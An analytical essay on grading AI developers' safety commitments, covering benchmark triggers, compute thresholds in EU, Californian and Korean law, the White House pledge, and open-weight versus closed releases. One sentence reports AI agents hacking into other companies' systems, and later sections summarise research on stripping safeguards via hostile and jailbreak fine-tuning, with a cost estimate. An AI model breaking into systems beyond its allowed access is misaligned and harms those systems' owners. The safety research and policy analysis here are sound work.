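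The uniform checklist gives the halt the same credit as the yearly review, although the halt is what makes the trigger safe at the faster pace. The trigger checklist doesn't cover what the tests will contain or what happens if a model fails them, so a company could get full marks and then run poor tests. The example also treats the 60% as known, but in practice nobody knows exactly where on a coding benchmark the danger starts.

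Applied to the real policies, the three questions give these results:

| Policy | Measurable? | Monitored? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic (2024) | Yes, 50% on LiveCodeBench | Yes, with quarterly reports to the board | Probably when written, thanks to the halt |
| Naver (2024) | Partly; "frontier" is vague | Yes, every three months for frontier AI | Unclear, with no dangerous level named |
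| Naver (2026) | No capability trigger | – | – |
| Cohere (2025) | No capability trigger | – | – |
| METR's template | Yes, once a company fills in the scores | Yes, with an outside auditor | Yes, if the company sets the scores low enough |

Magic does much better than Cohere here, though only three points separated them in SaferAI's study. Magic committed to a point at which it would have to do more and Cohere didn't, which is a useful distinction between companies behind the frontier.

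### How triggers fail

Benchmarks become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum. The best LiveCodeBench score nearly doubled in about two years, from around Magic's 50% trigger to over 90%. A 50% trigger still works, since a model passes 50% long before it reaches 90%, but a second, higher trigger is harder to set because strong and very strong models get similar scores. METR's reference scores already show this on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where GPT-4o got 85.7% and the much stronger reasoning model o1 got 91.8%. Whether a model reaches a trigger set between those two scores could depend on a handful of badly written questions. Replacing the benchmark is better than raising the trigger score, and Magic's policy allows both.

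Coding benchmarks also measure only some kinds of danger. A developer could train a model heavily on biology and barely change its LiveCodeBench score. METR's condition on chemical and biological data covers this case, but Magic's 50% trigger doesn't.

The company usually runs the tests itself, and passing the trigger brings costly duties. Magic's engineers run the benchmarks, and outside advisers may take part. Results can come out low without any cheating, because scores depend on how hard the testers try. The reference score of 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview on a test of laboratory protocols used the consensus of 32 attempts. A company that allowed one attempt might get a lower score and stay under its trigger. METR's template lets companies use such methods "where appropriate", which gives them a lot of discretion. It would be better to fix the method in advance and publish it with the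 scores, so that outsiders could repeat the test on any model they can use.

Some companies also get a much more capable model without a large training run, by starting from someone else's. *Developer tools*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, lists a November 2026 report that the coding company Cognition had built its SWE-2.1 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fine-tuning normally takes far less compute than the original training. If a company with a rule like Naver's sixfold one counted only its own compute, it could therefore replace its own weak model with one of the best open-weight models without setting off the trigger. A benchmark trigger would catch the change if the company ran the test when it adopted the new model, rather than waiting for its own next training run. 01.AI, which now fine-tunes other developers' models, would need a trigger of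 this kind.

Even a company that trains its own models can catch up quickly. Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. It then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and beat every open-weight base model it tested at predicting unseen text. It estimates that a model this good would have cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's methods. Magic got so much more out of each unit of compute that a trigger based on raw compute would have been far too low a measure of these models' capability.

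The tenfold step is also a problem for Magic's own trigger. Magic checks the benchmark at the end of a training run, and a single run of that size could take a model from below 50% to far above it. The halt would then come only after the company already had the model it had promised to prepare for. The forecasts in METR's template are meant to avoid this. A developer that knows how its scores rise with compute can estimate the result of a large run before starting it, and build the tests first if the estimate is above the threshold.

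## Deciding in advance who is covered: legal thresholds and narrower pledges

Magic and Naver chose their own triggers. Legislators in the European Union, California and South Korea have written triggers into law, based mostly on the amount of computing used to train a model. A company below the legal threshold has none of the law's duties on severe risk, so a grader doesn't have to choose between giving it a zero, passing it by default and excluding it. But the grader still has to find out whether the company is below the threshold, and companies rarely publish the figure needed to tell.

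The laws measure training compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. A common estimate for a language model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

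That puts the model above the EU's threshold and below California's and South Korea's.

### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act has extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Seoul footnote uses almost the same words, and the Act's definition on its own would be just as hard to apply as the footnote's.

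However, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official page with the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Commission can amend this threshold as technology changes.

Compute can overstate or understate a model's risk, so the Act has a correction for each case. A company above the threshold can try to show from its model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The burden of proof is on the company. The Commission rejects arguments that the company hasn't sufficiently substantiated, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

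The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It considers benchmark results and reach, among other things, and presumes a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The Commission's guidelines set a separate test for companies that fine-tune other developers' models. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model generally takes on the duties itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so a company like 01.AI would usually not be covered.

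### Lighter duties inside the Code of Practice

A company with a systemic-risk model can show that it complies by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It must adopt a safety framework, assess each model before release and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The depth of this work should be proportionate to the risk, so companies that cross the threshold don't all have to do the same amount.

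The Code also makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, and for small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have financial limits. The law may exempt these companies from some reporting. One board member can oversee risk instead of a committee, and the board can review the company's risk management itself, without an internal audit department. A small company that needs help finding outside evaluators can ask the AI Office.

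This relief mostly covers how a company organises itself. The Code still calls for a small company to test a dangerous model properly. That seems right, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on how many people built it.

A second kind of relief depends on the model. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold for the risk in question:

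1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The company must also have enough information about that model, which the Code assumes it has for its own models. And there must be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

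A similarly safe model doesn't need outside evaluators, and if the status holds for every risk, the company can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that simultaneously trains three Claude models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet, it doesn't have to start again with Sonnet.

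The Code is stricter than G42's similar rule because benchmark scores alone aren't enough. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### California and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

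Every frontier developer has to publish basic information when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large developers have to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, the law's closest equivalent to the central Seoul promise. The revenue test spares start-ups this paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded company with an extremely capable model and no products to sell could be exempt from the framework requirement.

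SB 53 has no procedure for designating a model that falls below the threshold. It also counts only compute that the company itself has used or intends to use, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not covered. A state agency reviews the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which requires at least 10²⁶ operations. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company with such a system has to assess and reduce those risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. When the law took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model anywhere that met all the conditions.

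A separate part of the Act covers high-impact uses, such as some in health care and hiring, whatever the size of the model. Naver's 2026 framework follows this part. Revenue matters in South Korea only for deciding which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. A foreign company must appoint one if it reaches 1 trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won in annual revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in the country.

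### Applying the tests to five signatories

None of the five companies in the table publishes training compute for all its models, so most of the answers are estimates or unknown. The EU's test also applies only if a company offers the model in the EU.

| Company | EU: above 10²⁵ | California: above 10²⁶ | California: revenue above $500 million | South Korea: at least 10²⁶, plus the risk conditions |
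|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Very unlikely for phone models; unknown for larger ones | Unknown, unlikely | Yes | Unknown, unlikely |
| Naver | Unknown | Unknown, unlikely | Yes | Unknown, unlikely |
| Mistral | Probably | Unknown | Probably not in 2025 | Unknown |
| G42 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown, probably | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

Samsung is the easiest company to classify. Training a phone model with 4 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fortieth of the EU's threshold. The Midas Project had to decide what grade to give Samsung for a framework about devices. Under the AI Act, nobody would have to judge such a framework unless Samsung trained a much bigger model or the Commission designated one of its models.

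The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Mistral has until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance because it was already on the market when the duties began. A larger successor released after the duties began would have to comply now.

The European Commission lists Mistral and Amazon as signatories of the Code, but not Samsung, Naver or G42. Signing doesn't show that a company is above the threshold, because the Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright for general-purpose models of any size. The signatories include small developers, such as Pleias, that are unlikely to have a systemic-risk model.

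Mistral's position also shows that a law can give regulators evidence that graders can't see. If Mistral has a systemic-risk model, the Code requires it to give the AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. But Mistral has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore have read a Mistral framework that METR and the Future of Life Institute have never seen. In that case, Mistral would still have broken its Seoul promise to publish, but an F for having no framework would be wrong. California avoids this problem by requiring large frontier developers to publish their frameworks.

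The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. A complete list would let a grader replace the guesses in the EU column with yes or no.

### Six companies at the White House

A pledge can also be narrower because fewer companies sign it. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments.

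The text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
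- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement

The pledge responded to a problem at frontier AI companies. According to The Korea Herald's *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Asking Samsung to sign would have done little to solve that problem.

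All four layers apply to all six companies, so a scorecard would have 24 scores, with no need for a "not applicable" option. Some scores could be revealing. In SaferAI's study, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia each got zero for internal audit, which is similar to the second layer. A grader could check in a year whether they had set up an internal audit team.

But the pledge is vague about much else. It is one page long and has no penalties or timetable (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Trump called it "morally binding" and was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Press accounts of the text give no compute or revenue figure for a frontier model, so the list of signatures determines who is covered, as a threshold does in the three laws.

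That list doesn't follow capability closely. In Magic's mathematics test, Nvidia's model came last and Magic's slightly beat xAI's, yet Nvidia is a member and Magic isn't. The leaders of Amazon and Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. According to Stan, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the pledge and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. The membership therefore probably reflects who was invited and willing more than a judgment about whose models are dangerous.

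A company that stays out of a narrow pledge gets no grade on it. Google can fail the Joint Commitment, but Amazon can't because it isn't a member. G42, another Seoul signatory, isn't a member either, although it had already promised annual external audits, which are roughly the third layer.

### The price of a clear line

The main benefit of fixing the scope first is that a company fails only if it misses a requirement that applies to it. A large frontier developer in California that publishes no framework has broken the law, however anyone reads a footnote. Samsung, meanwhile, isn't listed as failing for leaving out plans that it has little use for.

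Compute, however, is a rough proxy for capability, and it gets rougher as training methods improve. Magic spent about $4 million on the training run whose model beat every open-weight base model the company tested. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, $4 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Newer chips might double that figure, but it would still be below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. The EU's presumption would therefore probably not cover Magic's model, although it covers Meta's Llama 3.1, which used nearly four times the threshold amount of compute and was well behind the leading models by 2026.

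The Commission could correct this by designating Magic's model if Magic offered it in the EU. California couldn't do the same. Even if a later Magic model passed 10²⁶ operations, the company would have to publish a framework only if its revenue also passed $500 million.

A fixed threshold also means that two almost identical models can carry very different obligations. A company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations has to adopt a framework, normally find outside evaluators and, under the Code, report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. A company that uses 0.9 × 10²⁵ has to do none of this unless the Commission designates its model. This gives developers a reason to stop just short of the threshold, or to count their compute in whatever way keeps them under it.

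Letting officials choose avoids a sharp cutoff but can make it hard to know who is covered. Under a June 2026 order from Trump, the director of the National Security Agency leads the decision on which models the government should examine. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) worried that such vague criteria could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. In August the leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews, which the administration didn't plan to publish, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Without access to the framework, smaller developers can't prepare for a review and outside graders can't tell who has passed.

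Narrow membership has a different drawback. The six companies in the Joint Commitment are all American, while nine of the twenty Seoul signatories are based elsewhere. The Joint Commitment includes no company from China, South Korea, France or the United Arab Emirates, yet a dangerous model from any of these countries could do harm in all the others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November, similarly describes the risks of frontier models as inherently global and says that no state or company can manage all of them alone.

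It is debatable how much Seoul achieved by including so many kinds of companies. None of its three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025. But Naver, G42 and Samsung all published something, and there is no sign that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have made them do so. Naver's frameworks also support the broad approach, since the one it wrote after Seoul had a rule for increases in capability, while its later one, based on the law's categories, does not.

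A pledge can have many members and still set clear duties. The Code's signatories include Pleias and OpenAI, and the safety chapter binds either company only when it has a systemic-risk model. The Seoul signatories could adopt the same arrangement, with every company writing a short framework and those above a stated threshold doing the heavier work. Each company would also need to say whether it was above the threshold. A yearly statement of whether its largest training run had passed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations would reveal very little to competitors and would fill in most of the unknowns in the table.

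## Open-weight and closed developers on the same checklist

Two companies with equally powerful models can release them differently. A closed developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can monitor how people use the model, block some users and shut the model off. An open-weight developer lets anyone download the weights. It gives up that control on the day of release, but outsiders can then study the model's internals and test it however they like.

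The Seoul commitments are the same for open-weight and closed developers, and so are most scorecards. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, did badly on security in both of the large scoring studies. It got 0% for protecting model weights in the White House study, and SaferAI gave it 10% for containment (security against theft), compared with 74% for Amazon. The graders' stated reasons mostly concern missing documentation rather than Meta's openness.

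### Sorting the Seoul text

The items in AGORA's copy of the commitments fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| The same for both kinds of developer | Assessing risk before release (I), thresholds (II), rules for stopping (IV), assigned responsibilities (VI), public reporting (VII) |
| Different once the weights are public | Security for weights (III and the list of best practices), keeping safeguards adequate (V), labels on AI-generated audio and images |
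| Easier for outsiders to check on an open model | Red-teaming, reports on capabilities and limitations, whether a model has crossed a threshold, reports of flaws |

Even in the first group, the same promise can require different work from open and closed developers. Commitment I covers a model's "foreseeable use and misuse". An open developer can easily foresee that someone will download its model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the developer has to test that altered version too. Commitment IV requires developers to judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. A closed developer can revisit that judgment every month, but an open developer makes it only once.

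The security items cover only "unreleased" weights. Theft was no longer a risk once Meta had published a Llama model, but the weights still needed protection before then. Meta might have decided after the final tests not to release the model, and an earlier theft could have made the weights available anyway.

The commitments don't mention monitoring users or withdrawing a model. Commitment V comes closest, since it has companies monitor whether their safeguards are adequate and add more "as needed". A closed developer can add a filter overnight, while an open-weight developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

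Labelling has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI a point for marking images because it had built Content Credentials, a record of where an image came from, into its online service. But people can also skip this safeguard by downloading the company's flagship model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, and running it without the service.

Openness helps with the third group. Anyone can repeat a test on a downloaded Llama model, and the result stays valid because the file doesn't change, whereas a company can alter a hosted model without telling anyone. But the weights don't show which tests the developer ran beforehand, who approved the release, or what stronger models the company has not released.

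Neither study gave much credit for this kind of openness, since both relied on what companies had written. Wang and colleagues noted that Stability AI's open releases help other people do safety research, but gave it no point for advancing such research itself. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers counted only information beyond what was public, but they still gave Meta a point for sharing with other companies because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Their rule makes sense for early warnings, because a government that learns about a dangerous ability on release day has no time to prepare.

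### Where Meta lost its points

The White House study has three criteria on weight security, and Meta failed all of them. On the first, Wang and colleagues found that Meta had not specifically described security practices for the weights of its Llama models. On the second, Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it did. The third is about limiting access to the weights to staff who need it, but the scorers repeated their explanation about insider threats, so they didn't justify that zero. None of the three explanations mentioned openness.

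The scores of the other companies are more suggestive. Seven of the sixteen had flagship models with downloadable weights: Cohere, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI. Together they earned 2 of a possible 21 points for weight security, or 10%. The seven companies with closed flagship models earned 6 of 21, or 29%. (Palantir and Scale AI, judged on platforms, fit neither group.)

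A company that plans to publish its weights may well see less reason to write about protecting them, but having an open flagship didn't rule out a good score. Microsoft earned both of the open group's points with a 2023 description of its general controls on AI technology, although the scorers were judging it on Phi-4, an open-weight model. The closed developers' scores also varied, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earning all six of the group's points and Adobe, Apple and Inflection getting zero.

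*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a plainer reason for Meta's 10%. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and limit access to a few experts, but didn't explain how. The scorers called these measures "high level" and wanted more detail. Amazon described its measures in nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses and the certified service that stores its keys. It also checks some of its security components with formal methods, mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended.

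Meta did much better on its security goals. SaferAI gave it 75% for setting goals at different levels of danger, while OpenAI got 10%. G42, which also publishes open-weight models, got 90% for its goals, and the scorers praised Nvidia, another open-weight developer, for describing its containment measures in detail. Meta seems to have lost most of its points because of missing documentation.

Containment also makes up only about 4.4% of the total score. If the scorers had excluded it for Meta, its overall score of 21% would have risen by less than a point. A default pass would have raised it to about 25%, slightly ahead of G42's 24%. That would have been generous, since Meta hadn't explained how it protected its models before release.

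Other parts of the rubric that seem likely to hurt an open developer hardly lowered Meta's scores. SaferAI noted that Meta had no process for withdrawing a model, probably because it publishes weights. Yet Meta got 50% on that criterion, which also covers pausing development, and no company did better. Meta had the highest score, 63%, for finding new risks after release, partly because it planned regular workshops with experts to think through new threats, which a company can do without seeing users' conversations.

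### What Meta promised about releasing models

The version of Meta's framework that SaferAI graded sorts models by how much they would help someone carry out a threat scenario. In one scenario, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network with no human help. Meta also wants to prevent people with little skill from gaining access to known biological or chemical weapons.

| Risk level | What the model does | Meta's decision | Who has access |
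|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables someone to carry out a scenario | Stop development if safeguards can't reduce the risk | A small number of experts |
| High | Helps significantly, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Don't release it outside the company | A core research team |
| Moderate | Helps less than that | May release it, with safeguards that depend on test results and the release plan | Depends on the release plan |

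Meta made clear commitments for the models it would keep inside the company but vague ones for those it might publish. It promised to reduce high risks "to moderate levels" without defining a moderate level, so it scored only 10% for its goals for safeguards against misuse. It also promised to test whether those safeguards would withstand attack, but only for models it was not considering for external release. An open developer needs that test most for the models it publishes, because attackers can work on them for years.

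Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but a year later it launched its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed one, though it said it hoped to open future versions. The security items in the Seoul text apply to Muse Spark's weights for as long as Meta keeps them unreleased, so Meta's thin account of its security matters more for Muse Spark than it did for Llama.

It is better to classify each release than each company, because some companies, including OpenAI, have both kinds of model.

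### Equal harm and added risk

The strongest argument for one standard is that a victim of a cyberattack suffers the same harm whether the attacker downloaded the model or used it through a service. If graders required less of open developers because those developers can't monitor users, a company could avoid a duty by publishing its weights.

This argument is stronger because nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. People also find better ways to use a model after it comes out, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. A closed developer can restrict access if it finds that its model has become too dangerous, but an open developer can't, so it needs to leave a larger safety margin from the start.

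But this argument supports holding open-weight and closed developers to the same limit on risk, not requiring the same safeguards from both. Different safeguards can meet the same limit.

Defenders of open models reply that a release matters only if it gives attackers something they didn't already have. If an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding another protects almost nobody. Meta built this idea into its highest risk level, which covers only models that "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

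However, small additions add up. Suppose the best open model scores 45 on a test of dangerous abilities, and a score of 60 would be unacceptable. Five companies then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. Each company can truthfully say that it added very little, but the fifth model scores 60. SaferAI makes a similar criticism of standards that depend on what competitors do. Comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, as in METR's template, would avoid the problem.

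Some closed developers also have policies that take added risk into account. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider how much risk it adds compared with its competitors, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had reached the same capability without them. If a grader accepts low added risk as a defence for open developers, closed developers should be able to use it too.

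Outsiders' ability to inspect open weights is a better reason for separate criteria. Inspection provides the public with evidence that a closed developer can offer only by giving evaluators access, and a rubric could reward both ways of providing it. But outsiders may find a serious danger only after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Inspection is more useful if the developer gives independent testers access before publishing the weights.

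### Can safeguards survive a download?

Open developers have a stronger case if attackers can't easily remove the safeguards built into their models' weights. The usual safeguard, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, is easy to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that safeguards added after a model's main training have generally failed to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

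Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove by simulating such attacks during training. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues then tested this defence and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or different training settings, could be enough to defeat them. A safeguard that works only against the exact attack its designers had in mind is poor evidence that a model is safe to release permanently.

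O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, first with a list of keywords and then with a classifier that checked the documents the list had caught. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times better than the earlier methods they compared, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

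This is the most encouraging result for open developers, but the attack was cheap. By the usual estimate of training compute, it took:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for Magic's training run, that is about nine hours on one Nvidia H100, or less than $20. Collecting the right text would be harder than paying for the computing, but a determined group could spend far more on both. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that the researchers put in the prompt, so an attacker could supply it by connecting a model to a search tool.

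Later work suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of very different sizes on data from which they had removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. But that model was small by commercial standards, and the result may not carry over from medicine to dangerous knowledge. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, since a vaccine researcher needs some of the same biology as someone making a weapon.

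*TamperBench* (2026) is closer to what a grader needs, because it tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and adjusted the attack settings for each model. Tests like this make it harder for a developer to look safe by choosing a weak attack. Fine-tuning on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) was usually the most damaging attack.

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained them to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" danger level in OpenAI's framework. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased what people could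 do in biology.

Although OpenAI tested its own product and had an interest in the result, the test is the kind of evidence Commitment IV calls for from an open developer. It measures what an attacker could have after downloading the model, and OpenAI could still have cancelled the release after seeing the result.

### Scoring an open and a closed developer

Suppose an open-weight developer and a closed developer have equally capable models, and both set their threshold at 60 on a test of dangerous abilities. Someone who fine-tunes the open model for misuse can get it to score 50, while someone who can only jailbreak the closed model through its developer's service can get it to score 35.

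On a uniform list of ten criteria, an open-weight developer and a closed developer both meet six: tests before release, thresholds, a rule for stopping, named managers, public reports and a way for outsiders to report flaws. The other four are about controlling the released model: securing the weights, detecting insider threats, monitoring users and being able to withdraw the model. The closed developer meets all four and gets 100%, while the open developer gets 60%. Excluding those four for the open developer raises its score to 100% too, although it hasn't shown that its release was safe.

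A second list keeps the six shared criteria but replaces the other four with questions about evidence.

| Question | Open developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Did it test the strongest version an attacker could get? | Yes, by fine-tuning the model for misuse | Yes, with jailbreaks and an audit of its weight security |
| Is the score below 60 after adding 5 points for better techniques later? | Yes, 55 | Yes, 40 |
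| Did it prepare for being wrong? | Yes, by offering only a hosted version for three months first | Yes, by rehearsing how to withdraw the model |
| Did outsiders repeat the tests? | Yes | No |
| Total, with the six shared criteria | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The open developer is now slightly ahead because it has better evidence. The second list still accounts for security, since the closed developer's estimate of 40 depends on nobody stealing the weights. With this model, though, even someone who stole them would reach only 55.

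Then both companies build a stronger model, which scores 70 after fine-tuning and 45 with jailbreaks through the service. With the extra 5 points, the open developer's release comes to 75, well above its threshold, and the closed developer's comes to 50. On the uniform list, the open developer still gets 60% and the closed developer 100%, so the grades don't distinguish the acceptable open release from the dangerous one.

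The second list is also flawed, because the open developer loses one point and ties with the closed developer at 9 out of 10 even though it has released a model above its own threshold. A grader should therefore make the second question a condition for passing. If a company can't show that its chosen form of release keeps the risk below its threshold, good marks for reporting and management shouldn't make up for that.

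The closed developer's security also matters much more now, because anyone who stole the weights could reach 70. If the developer can't support its claim that the weights are safe from theft, it should fail too. This standard is demanding, and real tests don't give such clean numbers, but both companies can be held to it without either having to do something its form of release makes impossible.

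### Exemptions for open models in law

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. These developers still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the heaviest duties by publishing its weights.

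Publishing a model's weights isn't enough to qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines rule out restrictions like the one in Llama's licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. California's SB 53 has no general exemption for open models.

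The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers weight security more precisely than either scoring study. A company must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. It is also exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable model than its own. Under these rules, a grader wouldn't mark Meta down for not protecting Llama's weights after release, but would still look at how Meta had protected them beforehand. A closed developer would also be excused if its model was less capable than the best open one.
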